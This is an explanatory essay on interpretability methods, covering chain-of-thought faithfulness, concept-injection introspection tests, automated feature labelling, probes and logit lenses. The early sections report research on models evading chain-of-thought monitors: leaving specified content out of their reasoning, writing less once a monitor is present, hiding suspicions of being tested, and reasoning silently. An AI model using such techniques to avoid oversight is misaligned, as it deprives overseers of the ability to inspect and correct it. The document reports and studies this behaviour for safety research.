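Claude explained its sum after giving the answer, so the explanation could not have contributed to the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and may be part of the computation. It has to be when a problem takes more dependent steps than the model's layers can carry out before it picks a token. Information at one token position moves only upward through the layers. Attention can fetch information from earlier positions, but a layer can use only what the layers below it produced there. In a model with 32 layers, a series of dependent steps can therefore pass through at most 32 layers before the model picks a token. To carry out more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result, which then enters the first layer with the rest of the text.

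In *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, Emmons, Jenner and colleagues (2025) distinguish a chain of thought that rationalises an answer from one that computes it. They repeated earlier experiments on unfaithful reasoning, but made the behaviour too hard for the models to manage without writing. The models then exposed their reasoning. The experiments of Turpin and Chen used hints that gave away the answer, so they tested written reasoning where models need it least. I think this largely reconciles their results with OpenAI's.

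Even when a model needs its written reasoning to reach an answer, the text may not mean what it appears to mean. In principle, the model could express an intermediate result in words that a reader would interpret differently. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) described monitoring this reasoning as promising but imperfect and possibly fragile, and urged developers to consider how their decisions might affect it.

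### Reports of injected concepts

None of these tests shows whether a model can ever report on its internal states. A correct self-description might come from the training text, as the incorrect description of carrying probably did. To rule this out, an experimenter needs an internal state whose content is known but does not appear in the prompt.

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) tested whether a model can notice a concept added to its activations. He recorded the model's activations on a prompt about a word and subtracted the average for other words to get a vector for that concept. He added the vector to the model's activations during an unrelated conversation, told the model that he might be injecting a thought, and asked whether it noticed one. When he added a vector for text in capital letters, Claude Opus 4.1 reported a thought that seemed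 to be about loudness or shouting.

Steering pushes a model to write about the injected concept, so the model could notice an odd word in its own output and infer that a concept had been injected, as any outside reader could. Lindsey therefore required the model to report the injection before naming the concept. He also asked unrelated questions whose correct answer was "no", to check that the injection did not simply make the model more likely to answer "yes".

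At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials. It never reported an injected thought in 100 trials without an injection, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. Guessing is very unlikely to produce these results, because the model had to name one of 50 concepts. But it missed most injections, so if it doesn't report a state, that is very weak evidence that the state is absent. Injected vectors are also artificial, and a model that can detect them may still be unable to report how it adds two numbers.

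In another experiment, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, such as "bread", as if the model had written it, and asked whether the model had meant to. The model usually called the word an accident. If he had also injected the "bread" vector into the activations before that point, the model more often said the word was intended and gave a reason for it. The judgement about intention was accurate in that it depended on the model's earlier internal state, which the transcript did not show, but the equally fluent reason was made up.

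### Harder problems, less written reasoning

There is most reason to trust a chain of thought when a model needs it to solve the problem, and newer models can solve much harder problems without one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before their release. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2 December 2026) notes that developers now typically use one frontier model to monitor another by reading its actions and reasoning. In the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties this monitoring depends on are weakening, some faster than the team had anticipated.

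One measurement uses mathematics problems that a model has to solve without writing any working. *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), reports that GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the earlier models in the comparison managed problems of at most about 6 minutes. Both times are estimates of difficulty. They show that a model can now do a good deal of reasoning without writing it down, but they do not show how it solves the problems.

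GPT-6 Astra also writes out its reasoning less often than its predecessors. OpenAI told Mills that it had not intended this change (*AI models are becoming unknowable*, 2026). Lindsey's December update on the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team describes a similar change in Claude Mythos 5.2.

The most detailed study of the causes is OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues. They measured how well models reason without a chain of thought and how far models can control what they write in one. Models get better at reasoning without a chain of thought as their perplexity after initial training falls, meaning that they predict text better. Some architectural changes improve this ability too. Since better prediction is the main aim of initial training, developers can hardly avoid this effect while building stronger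 models. Wang and colleagues call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning.

A chain of thought is better evidence of a model's reasoning when the model cannot easily control what it contains. In *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*, OpenAI measured this control by giving models explicit instructions about what their reasoning could contain while they worked on real tasks. The models followed these instructions poorly, even when they knew that someone was monitoring them. Larger models had more control, and all the models had less when they reasoned for longer. Wang and colleagues have since found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can increase control.

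AISI also found that recent models are better than older ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, 凤凰网 reports, though they still find it hard to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do anything similar in ordinary use. In OpenAI's own tests, agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they learned that a monitor was present. In other cases, models leave out a suspicion they seem to have, such as that they are being tested. Anthropic's researchers have detected such suspicions by using natural language autoencoders to translate activations into words.

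AISI still considers monitoring useful, particularly for behaviour that is hard to hide or requires long reasoning, but its researchers see no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

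## What do labels based on a feature's inputs and effects leave out?

As models write out less of their reasoning, anyone who wants to follow it has to rely more on their activations, whose features don't come with labels. Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's small Gemma 2 models, contains tens of millions of features. People cannot label that many by hand, so other language models write nearly all the labels. These models base each label on the texts that activate the feature, the output it promotes, or both.

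### From activating texts to a scored label

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to label the neurons of a much smaller model, GPT-2. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes an open-source pipeline from EleutherAI with the same basic design. The pipeline records the features' activations on ten million tokens of text. For each feature, it selects passages of 32 tokens, marks the tokens that activated the feature and lists how strongly each one did. An "explainer" model, usually Llama 3.1 70B, then briefly describes what the marked passages have in common. If the marked words are "over the moon", "till the cows come home" and "than meets the eye", a sensible label would be "idioms".

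Another model then tests the label without seeing the feature's activations. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues introduced, this model uses the label to predict the feature's strength at every token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths. Predictions that were all half the true strength would still score perfectly, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

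Simulation takes a lot of compute, so Paulo and colleagues developed tests that need less. In detection, the model uses the feature's label to predict which passages activate the feature. If the label is about American football positions, specifically the tight end, the model should pick out a passage about the tight end Rob Gronkowski but not one about the names of months in *The Lord of the Rings*. In fuzzing, each passage has some tokens highlighted, and the model predicts whether they are the ones that activate the feature.

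The tests do not always rank labels the same way. Across 600 features, simulation scores had a rank correlation of 0.70 with fuzzing scores and 0.44 with detection scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger explainer than Llama, wrote labels that scored not much higher than Llama's, and both models' labels scored about as well as human-written ones.

### How a poor label can score well

Suppose the feature in the football example responds only to "tight end", but the explainer labels it "American football". Few passages chosen at random from a large corpus are about football, so this overly broad label would score almost as well as the correct one in a detection test.

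The test also does not reflect how rare most features are. Paulo and colleagues score each label on 100 activating and 100 non-activating passages. Suppose a label scores well, letting the scorer sort 90% of each group correctly, but the feature is active in only one ordinary passage in a thousand. Among 100,000 ordinary passages, the scorer would pick out 90 of the 100 that activate the feature and 9,990 that do not, so over 99% of its picks would be wrong.

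A label fails on precision if some text fits it but does not activate the feature, and on recall if the feature also activates on text that the label does not cover. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang et al., 2023) examined OpenAI's neuron labels, and *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) cites it for the warning that explanations in words lead to both kinds of error. Huang and colleagues also found that the usual scores are a poor guide to whether a label predicts what happens when someone changes the neuron's value.

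The label also depends on which passages the explainer sees. When Paulo and colleagues showed it only the passages with the strongest activations, it wrote short, specific labels that fitted weaker activations less well. Passages from the whole range of activation strengths led to labels that covered more cases, though some were too broad to be useful. One of the pipeline's labels begins "Proper nouns and common nouns that refer to people, places, ideas, or concepts", which describes much of the English vocabulary. It scored 0.56 on fuzzing, where guessing would score about 0.5. A researcher who both writes and tests labels using only the passages with the strongest activations will not notice how badly the labels fit weaker ones.

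A feature's label can depend on which collection of texts is used to produce it. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) cites for this problem *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2021), which studied an early language model. For example, a feature that responds to any quantity with a unit could look like "recipe ingredients" in a collection of cookery writing and like "drug dosages" in medical records. Each label would pass tests on the collection it came from and fail on the other.

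The choice of corpus can affect how many features can be labelled from their activations. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the features in one large set of SAEs for Gemma 2 9B never activated on a ten-million-token sample of the RedPajama corpus. That sample therefore contained no passages to show the explainer for those features. On another corpus, closer to the SAEs' training text, only 1% never activated.

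Liu and Deng write that labels based on the texts that activate a feature "have been shown to be superficial and oversimplified", citing *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* by Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) rather than testing this themselves. Liu and Deng's own objection is that even an accurate description of the texts gives no information about the feature's effects. In *SAEVerbalizer*, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) also call explanations from observed behaviour superficial, and train a model to describe a feature from its vector instead.

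A more thorough explainer does not seem to be enough to solve the problem. Parkhamchuk and Payne, in *automating interpretability with agents 2*, judged that 38% of the labels from Delphi, EleutherAI's labelling software, were failures. Some were factually wrong or hard to read, and others described the inputs of a feature whose main role was its effect on the output. They then built an agent that could form hypotheses about a feature, run causal experiments and revise its label. Its labels scored about the same as Delphi's. The agent may not have been good enough, but Parkhamchuk and Payne also consider that the scores may stop rising even when labels improve.

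### Interpretable without a label

A low score is also ambiguous, because a clear feature with a bad label can score as badly as a feature with no clear meaning. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, avoid this problem by leaving out the label. They show a person or a model five passages, four of which activate a feature, and ask which one is the intruder. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

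Paulo and Belrose did the task themselves for 105 features of a very small model. They were right 64% of the time, or 78% when the four passages came from the strongest activations. Their accuracy was above 80% for about a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs.

So most of these features followed a pattern that a reader could pick up from four examples. Paulo and Belrose question the usual assumption that an interpretable feature's meaning must fit into a few words. People can recognise a family resemblance or a style of writing without being able to define it, and a pipeline that requires a one-sentence label may count such a feature as uninterpretable. But the test still covers only inputs, so it cannot show what the feature does to the model's output.

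### Three tokens in three dimensions

A feature's effect on the output is partly visible in its direction. Take a model with three-dimensional activations and a vocabulary of three tokens, whose columns in the unembedding are:

$$\text{cold} = (1, 0, 0), \qquad \text{hot} = (-1, 0, 0), \qquad \text{the} = (0, 1, 0)$$

Suppose a feature adds the vector $(2, -1, 0)$ to the activation. If we ignore the rescaling step before the unembedding, the vector's dot products with the three columns are 2 for "cold", −2 for "hot" and −1 for "the". Someone who labels the feature by its highest-scoring token would call it "cold".

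The scores translate directly into probabilities if no later layer changes the activation. Without the feature, an activation of $(0, 1, 0)$ gives "the" a probability of 58% and "cold" 21%. Adding the feature changes the activation to $(2, 0, 0)$ and raises the probability of "cold" to 87%. The lowest-scoring tokens also help to interpret a feature. A feature that promotes "cold" is probably about temperature if it suppresses "hot", but might be about illness if it suppresses "flu".

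A feature that adds $(0, 0, 3)$ scores zero for all three tokens, but it can still affect the output through a later attention head. For example, a head might attend to the position where the third coordinate is largest and copy the first coordinate from there to the end of the text. If the feature is active on a word whose activation is $(1, 0, 3)$, the head copies a 1 and the model favours "cold". If the activation is $(-1, 0, 3)$, the head copies a −1 and the model favours "hot". "Copy from here" would be a good label for this feature, but no list of tokens would suggest it.

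Real models have features of this sort. Liu and Deng used the weights of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 to predict which SAE features would strongly affect attention in the next layer, and then ablated them. In each of 35 sets of comparisons, ablating the predicted features typically changed the relevant attention at least nine times as much as ablating matched features did. The number of features that do point towards readable tokens varies a good deal with depth.

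The same problem occurs when one tries to read a feature's inputs from the weights. *Circuit Insights* (2025) describes a feature in layer 20 whose strongest direct connections are to the tokens "Penh", "Gaulle" and "Permanente". These tokens are more or less random and do not reflect what the feature does, because another feature in an earlier layer activates it.

### Labels from the output

Gur-Arieh and colleagues turned both ways of looking at the output into labelling methods. They did so partly in response to Huang and colleagues, who had found that the neurons OpenAI had labelled did not causally influence the concepts their labels named.

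Their first method, VocabProj (vocabulary projection), is the calculation from the three-token example with the rescaling step included. For a feature with vector $v_f$, it computes

$$w = W_U\,\text{LayerNorm}(v_f)$$

which gives one score per token. An explainer model sees the 50 highest-scoring and 50 lowest-scoring tokens and writes a label. The calculation takes a single matrix multiplication and needs no texts.

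The other method, TokenChange, runs the model on 32 random prompts of 32 tokens each, with the feature forced to a high value, and records how much every token's score changes on average. The explainer labels the feature from the tokens whose scores changed most. Since the change passes through the later layers, TokenChange can detect effects that VocabProj misses. It could still miss the feature that adds $(0, 0, 3)$, because an increase for "cold" in some prompts and for "hot" in others would average out to zero.

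Both methods take little computation. Gur-Arieh and colleagues estimate that labelling all the MLP features of Gemma 2 2B from activating texts takes about 140 times as much computation as VocabProj and 390 times as much as TokenChange.

The researchers compared the labels using one test for inputs and another for outputs. In the input-based test, a language model reads the label and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The label passes if the feature's average activation is higher on the first five. In the output-based test, the researchers amplify the feature while the target model continues openings such as "I think", and do the same for two randomly chosen features. A judge model then has to pick which of the three sets of texts matches the label. Random guessing would be right a third of the time.

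The table gives the percentage of labels that passed each test, with the input-based result first. "Combined evidence" means the explainer received the activating texts and both token lists, and "combined labels" means the researchers joined the three finished labels.

| Basis of the label | Gemma 2 2B, SAE features | Llama 3.1 8B, SAE features | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
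| Activating texts | 56.6 / 49.2 | 30.3 / 71.8 | 85.6 / 36.9 |
| VocabProj | 50.1 / 56.5 | 18.2 / 64.2 | 71.2 / 45.8 |
| TokenChange | 44.7 / 54.9 | 21.4 / 72.0 | 74.0 / 43.8 |
| Combined evidence | 66.6 / 64.9 | 36.0 / 71.2 | 86.2 / 41.8 |
| Combined labels | 57.7 / 66.9 | 28.5 / 75.4 | 84.9 / 44.6 |

The gap is most striking for neurons, whose labels from activating texts passed the input-based test 85.6% of the time but the output-based test only 36.9% of the time, barely better than guessing. Choosing the best of several such labels for each neuron raised the first figure to 89.8% but the second only to 39.0%, so labels that better described a neuron's inputs were hardly better at predicting its effects. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest this may be partly because neurons are harder to steer. If amplifying a neuron barely changes the model's text, a judge cannot match that text to any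 label, even an accurate one.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that input-side labels do better on the input-based test and output-side labels on the output-based test for every model and type of feature, but the Llama SAE features are an exception. For these features, labels from activating texts beat VocabProj on the output-based test, 71.8% to 64.2%, and equalled TokenChange. Combining the methods for Gemma's features added about ten percentage points on each test over the best single method. For neurons, VocabProj alone did as well as any combination on the output-based test.

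These percentages overstate how often a label is right. To pass the input-based test, sentences generated from the label only have to activate the feature more than unrelated sentences do. To pass the output-based test, the label only has to fit the feature's effects better than it fits those of two random features. "Temperature" and "cold" would both usually pass for a feature that promotes "cold". The input-based scores for neurons and SAE features are also not comparable. A neuron nearly always has a nonzero value, so a meaningless label would pass about half the time. An SAE feature is usually at zero, and the ten sentences generated from a meaningless label would usually all leave it at zero, which counts as a failure.

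### When the two labels differ

Gur-Arieh and colleagues also read pairs of labels for 100 Gemma features, one from activating texts and one from VocabProj, using only labels that had passed both tests. The two labels were similar in 41 cases. In 23, the VocabProj label was a broader version of the other, in another 23 the two described different aspects that made sense together, and in 13 they had no clear relation.

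The best argument for using both labels comes from the features whose two labels made sense together. One feature activates on text about business and financial competition and promotes words related to war. Either label alone would mislead, but together they suggest phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war". Another feature activates on words such as "inauguration", "election" and "funeral" and promotes "week", "day" and "year". *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, a blog post about the same research, suggests that this feature helps produce phrases like "election year".

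Output-side labels can also help find inputs that activate a feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 features of Gemma 2 2B that had no recorded activating texts, and built prompts from the tokens that these features promote or suppress. The prompts activated 62% of the features from the residual stream but only 9% of those from the MLPs. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a beginning-of-text marker and a single token. These prompts show that the features can activate, but not that they do in ordinary writing.

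Some features have a simple effect on the model's output but are hard to describe by the texts that activate them. Paulo and colleagues found one in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model produce words to do with reputation, but they could not find a simple description of the texts that activate it. It activates where such words are likely to come next, so describing those places would require describing how the model predicts those words. They expect this to matter more as models improve, because the computation that leads up to a feature may become too complicated to summarise while its effect on the output stays easy to describe.

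The output-side methods VocabProj and TokenChange can describe a feature only through tokens in the vocabulary. As Gur-Arieh and colleagues note, this works poorly for a feature that tracks a word's position in a text. The labels these methods produce also do not distinguish what a feature promotes from what it suppresses.

### Features that detect and features that produce

If some features mainly respond to a concept and others mainly produce it, a researcher who wants to steer a model has to know which are which. Arad and colleagues measure this with two scores. They project the feature onto the vocabulary and use the 20 highest-ranked tokens in both scores.

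The input score is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among those 20. The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model more likely to produce one of them. Arad and colleagues give the model the neutral opening "In my experience,", amplify the feature, and find the token among the 20 that now ranks highest. If that token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, they calculate

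$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p$$

The output score is this value minus the corresponding value without amplification. Computing it takes only one run of the model, because $P$ is close to zero for a neutral opening unless the feature raises it.

A feature in layer 8 of one of the Gemma models activates on "primary", with an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. When Arad and colleagues amplified it strongly, the model mostly repeated "school", as if "primary" had been the previous word. A feature in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and its projected tokens are forms of "hair". Amplifying it to a suitable strength made the model continue "She saw" with a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess.

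Few of the features tested, 100 from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, had both a high input score and a high output score. Input scores were high mainly in the first half of the layers, and output scores were high mainly in the last third. Features in between tended to score low on both, which fits the idea that they serve intermediate steps. But both scores depend on individual tokens. The "errors in code" feature in Claude 3 Sonnet would probably get a low input score because no short list of tokens covers all the errors it responds to.

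Arad and colleagues then steered only with features that had high output scores. They counted how often the 20 projected tokens appeared in the model's text, and the average roughly doubled. This test is not very independent, because the output score uses the same tokens. They therefore also used AxBench, a benchmark for steering methods, and report a two- to threefold improvement for SAEs.

Most of that improvement is relative to AxBench's published results. When Arad and colleagues steered with unfiltered SAE features, they already scored 0.293 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and 0.387 at layer 31, compared with the published 0.191 and 0.140. Filtering raised these scores to 0.546 and 0.470, a considerable gain at layer 20 and a modest one at layer 31. Asking the model in the prompt to express the concept scored above 1.07 at both layers.

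A clear label may be a poor guide to which features are good for steering. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs on three language models to study this. They selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's next-token probabilities, which improved steering by 52.5% over Arad and colleagues' output score. After this selection, they found practically no correlation between the features' interpretability and their usefulness for steering.

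### One feature, many effects

An output-side label describes a feature as having the same effect in every context. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee et al., 2026) tested this assumption by ablating the same feature in many contexts and comparing the changes in the scores of all tokens. If the feature had one fixed effect, these changes would point in the same direction across contexts, though their sizes could differ.

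Hoang and colleagues used three kinds of sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. SAEs do not rebuild activations perfectly, so the team compared the rebuilt activation without the feature to the rebuilt activation with it, not to the original. Any difference between the two runs was therefore due to the feature alone.

Hoang and colleagues borrow a distinction from programming, where a variable can hold either a value or a pointer to where a value is stored. A value-like feature represents fixed information, such as the country a city is in, while a pointer-like feature supports an operation on whatever the context supplies. To find pointer-like features, Hoang and colleagues use tasks that a model cannot solve from memory. In one, the prompt contains a string of random words followed by "enlarged" and later repeats the string, and the model has to answer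 "enlarged". Another uses made-up categories, such as "Every storpist is a stopin".

Few features of either kind had a single consistent effect. The effects of value-like features more often varied within a few directions, whereas those of pointer-like features were mostly scattered. We would expect scattered effects from a feature like $(0, 0, 3)$ in the three-token example, which raises the score of "cold" in one text and "hot" in another, although its role is the same in both. A feature with scattered effects can therefore still have a definite role, but no list of promoted tokens can describe it.

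The evidence for pointer-like features is thin. It comes from one layer of a small model, and the random-word task yielded only four or five features per SAE, compared with thousands for cities and countries. Still, it seems right that a feature can have a clear label and a real causal effect without being a reliable way to steer the model in one direction.

A feature's effect can also weaken when the kind of text changes, even if the feature still activates as before. *From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) studied GPT-2 small on sentences in which two people go somewhere and one gives something to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. It found 15 SAE features that each responded strongly to one name. Ablating such a feature reduced the model's preference for the correct name by 0.7, compared with an average preference of 3.7. With all 15 ablated, the model still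 chose correctly in 98% of cases.

Munigety then changed the wording, the names and the other content of the sentences. The features still activated in much the same way, but their causal effects became much weaker. Someone who monitored only the activations would have concluded that the features worked as before. More selective features also tended to have weaker causal effects (correlation −0.56), though 15 features are too few to put much weight on that number. GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards and the task is narrow, so we don't yet know how common this is in larger models.

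### What a label is good for

An input-side label is the right kind for detecting a concept, provided it was tested on weak activations, near misses and the sort of text the detector will run on. It gives little reason to expect that amplifying the feature will produce the concept or that ablating the feature will remove it. An output-side label is more useful for steering. However, a label obtained from the unembedding covers only the direct path to the output, and one obtained by amplification covers only the prompts and strengths that the researchers tried. For a feature like "trade war", the two labels together can explain much more than either alone, but they don't show how earlier layers compute the feature or which later components use it.

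One way to measure how much a description misses is to use it in place of the feature. A person or a language model predicts from the description how strongly each feature should activate on a text, and the target model runs on those predictions instead of the true values. If the descriptions captured most of what mattered, the model should perform almost as well as before. Paulo and Belrose tried this in earlier work and report mostly negative results.

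## What can simple tools read from weights and activations?

Some tools apply a fixed calculation to an activation or to a model's weights and return a number or a ranked list of tokens instead of a written description. They don't need a second language model, but a person still has to interpret the result.

### Training a linear probe

To build a linear probe for, say, whether a statement is true, a researcher collects statements with known answers, runs the target model on them and records the activation $h$ at one layer, often at the last token. The probe consists of a vector $w$ and a number $b$:

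$$p(\text{true}) = \text{sigmoid}(w\cdot h + b)$$

The sigmoid function converts any number into a probability. Training adjusts $w$ and $b$ until the probabilities fit the known answers, without changing the target model. The researcher then measures the probe's accuracy on new statements. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the method and found that classes became easier to separate with each successive layer.

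Probes are usually linear so that they do little computation of their own. In the XOR example, no straight line separates the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1), so a linear probe on the inputs fails. A linear probe works on the hidden layer of network A, where the network has computed XOR, because $h_1 - 2h_2$ gives the answer exactly. A probe with its own hidden layer would work even on the inputs, because it could compute XOR itself.

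Linear probes can also learn a task themselves rather than read the answer from a model's activations. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) trained probes to recognise parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag, so that "dog" might always count as a verb. Because the tags are random, a language model would not have learned them, and a probe can get them right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

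A linear probe was right 97.2% of the time on the real tags and 71.2% on the random tags. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference between a probe's two scores is its selectivity, which was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the probe with a hidden layer. Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can reverse their order. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better accuracy on the real tags than its second, but the second layer's selectivity was 5.4 points higher, possibly because individual words are easier to recognise in the first layer.

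A probe with a high control score could have memorised its answers, but the score does not show that it did. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) therefore treats low selectivity as a sign that we cannot tell what the probe relied on. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) criticises the measure, describing a probe that control tasks would rank as the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

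Random word tags also guard against only one shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether transplanting an activation from a chain of thought into another run will succeed. Transplants of earlier activations succeed more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. To rule this out, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. All 50 real probes in the main analysis did better than their controls.

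### Information that the model does not use

Suppose one coordinate of a model's activations is 1 for French text and 0 for everything else, but nothing later in the model uses this coordinate. A probe would detect French perfectly, but ablating the coordinate would not change any output.

Something similar happens in real models. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) found that when a model had picked the wrong one of several competing values, a linear probe on the final layer recovered the right value 73.9% of the time, 37 times the rate expected by chance. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied image models that count objects. In the last layers, probes easily read the count from activations that no longer influenced the answer. In the middle layers, some activations influenced the answer although probes could barely read the count from them. A probe's failure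 to read a property is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores it.

Models differ a good deal in how often they use what a probe finds. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested directions that encode which category a concept belongs to. In two Llama models, the directions worked fairly well both for reading the category and for changing the model's word predictions. In Qwen3 14B, they often worked reasonably well for reading the category but had little effect on the predictions.

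Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a single probe more closely. It detects truth in the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct when the model has been told to answer falsely. They ranked SAE features by how closely each one's direction matches the probe's vector $w$, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each feature. The top 200 features on each list included 22 that were on both, where chance would give two or three. Ablating features from both lists changed the model's answer in 13% to 27% of cases, depending on how many they removed. Ablating features that ranked high only on the probe's list changed 6% of answers, and ablating random features changed 1%.

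The gap may be smaller than these figures suggest. When Tiwari and colleagues ranked the features on half the statements and ablated them on the other half, the rates were 12.2% and 8.5%. Their first ranking also ignores how strongly each feature is active. When they selected the features that contributed most to the probe's readings, ablating them changed 17.6% of answers. So this probe does draw on features the model uses, but nobody could have identified them from its weights alone.

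### The logit lens

A probe measures only the property that someone trained it for. The logit lens requires no such choice and no training, because it uses the unembedding that the model already has. It applies the VocabProj calculation to the activation $h_\ell$ after layer $\ell$ instead of to a feature's vector:

$$\text{top-}k\big(W_U\cdot\text{norm}(h_\ell)\big)$$

Here norm is the rescaling step, and top-$k$ keeps the $k$ tokens with the highest scores. The final activation is $h_\ell$ plus whatever the later layers add, so the lens shows what the model would predict if those layers added nothing.

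The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist introduced the method in a 2020 post, *interpreting GPT*, and tried it on GPT-2. After the words "model with 175", the top token was "million" in the middle layers and a comma in the last layers, while the actual text continued with "billion". The lists of top tokens were sometimes nonsense in very early layers. They generally went from rough guesses of the right kind of word to something close to the final prediction, often well before the last layer.

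The lens works only if a layer represents a token in the same direction as the final layer does. This is plausible, since each layer adds to the residual stream and leaves the rest in place, but not guaranteed. In the three-token model from the previous section, suppose an early layer records the expected word "cold" in the third coordinate, giving the activation $(0, 1, 2)$. A later layer moves the record to the first coordinate, giving $(2, 1, 0)$. The lens gives "cold" a score of 2 on the later activation and ranks it first. On the earlier activation, it gives "the" a score of 1 and "cold" a score of 0, so we would wrongly conclude that the model had not yet arrived at "cold".

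*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that the logit lens works badly for several models. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often the input token in more than half of the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured certain tokens. Averaged over many texts, its probabilities differed from the model's final ones by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two Pythia models, one about 75 times as large as the other, differed by less than 0.01 bits.

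### Correcting for changes between layers

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues translates an activation into the form that the final layer uses before applying the logit lens:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_\ell$ and constant vector $b_\ell$, trained to make the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. In the three-token example, $A_\ell$ would move the third coordinate to the first. The tuned lens removed most of the bias and predicted the next token far better than the logit lens. It also seems to use much the same information as the model. In one layer of Pythia 410M, the directions that affected the lens most when ablated also tended to affect the model most (rank correlation 0.89).

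But a lens can predict the output well without reading much from the activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Anthropic, 2026) compared several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the first third of the layers, the tuned lens without $b_\ell$ gave almost the same readings as the logit lens, so its advantage there came almost entirely from a constant that is the same for every text. In later layers, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer before the model had reached it. On the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas, such a lens might show "Austin" at a layer where the model has only worked out "Texas".

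The same researchers propose a Jacobian lens, which replaces the training with a measurement. For each layer, they calculate how a small change in the activation would change the final activation at the same position and at later ones, and average the result over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad t' \geq t$$

The lens then applies the unembedding to $J_\ell h_\ell$. Its top tokens are words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce, now or later. In one test, Claude had to work out $3^2-2$ silently while copying a sentence about a painting. The lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven", though neither word was in the prompt or the output. On questions that need several steps, ablating the directions this lens finds changed the output about twice as much as ablating those found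 by the other two lenses. This lens predicts the model's next token less accurately than either of them, which the researchers consider a good sign.

An outside researcher whom Anthropic invited to comment replicated the core findings on Qwen 3.6 27B. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts the lens will help suggest hypotheses but will miss some concepts and produce many false positives. A LessWrong post, *j lens a failed replication on gpt 2*, reports less success with a much smaller, older model. Even in Claude, the readings from the first third of the layers are mostly uninterpretable. Those layers may represent nothing the model could put into words, or a single averaged matrix may be unable to translate across so many layers.

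Any fitted lens also depends on the texts used to fit it, which can influence the tokens it predicts (*Sparse Readout Prism*, 2026). *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a variant that sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian within each cluster, so that a single matrix doesn't have to fit every kind of text.

### Reading a feature from its weights

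Lenses and probes need activations, so the model must be run on text. Liu and Deng use only the weights of the SAE and the model. They treat a feature as a pair of vectors, an encoder column that reads from the residual stream and a decoder row that writes to it. The two can differ considerably, with an average cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way) of about 0.8 in Gemma-2-9B and much lower in Llama-3.1-8B.

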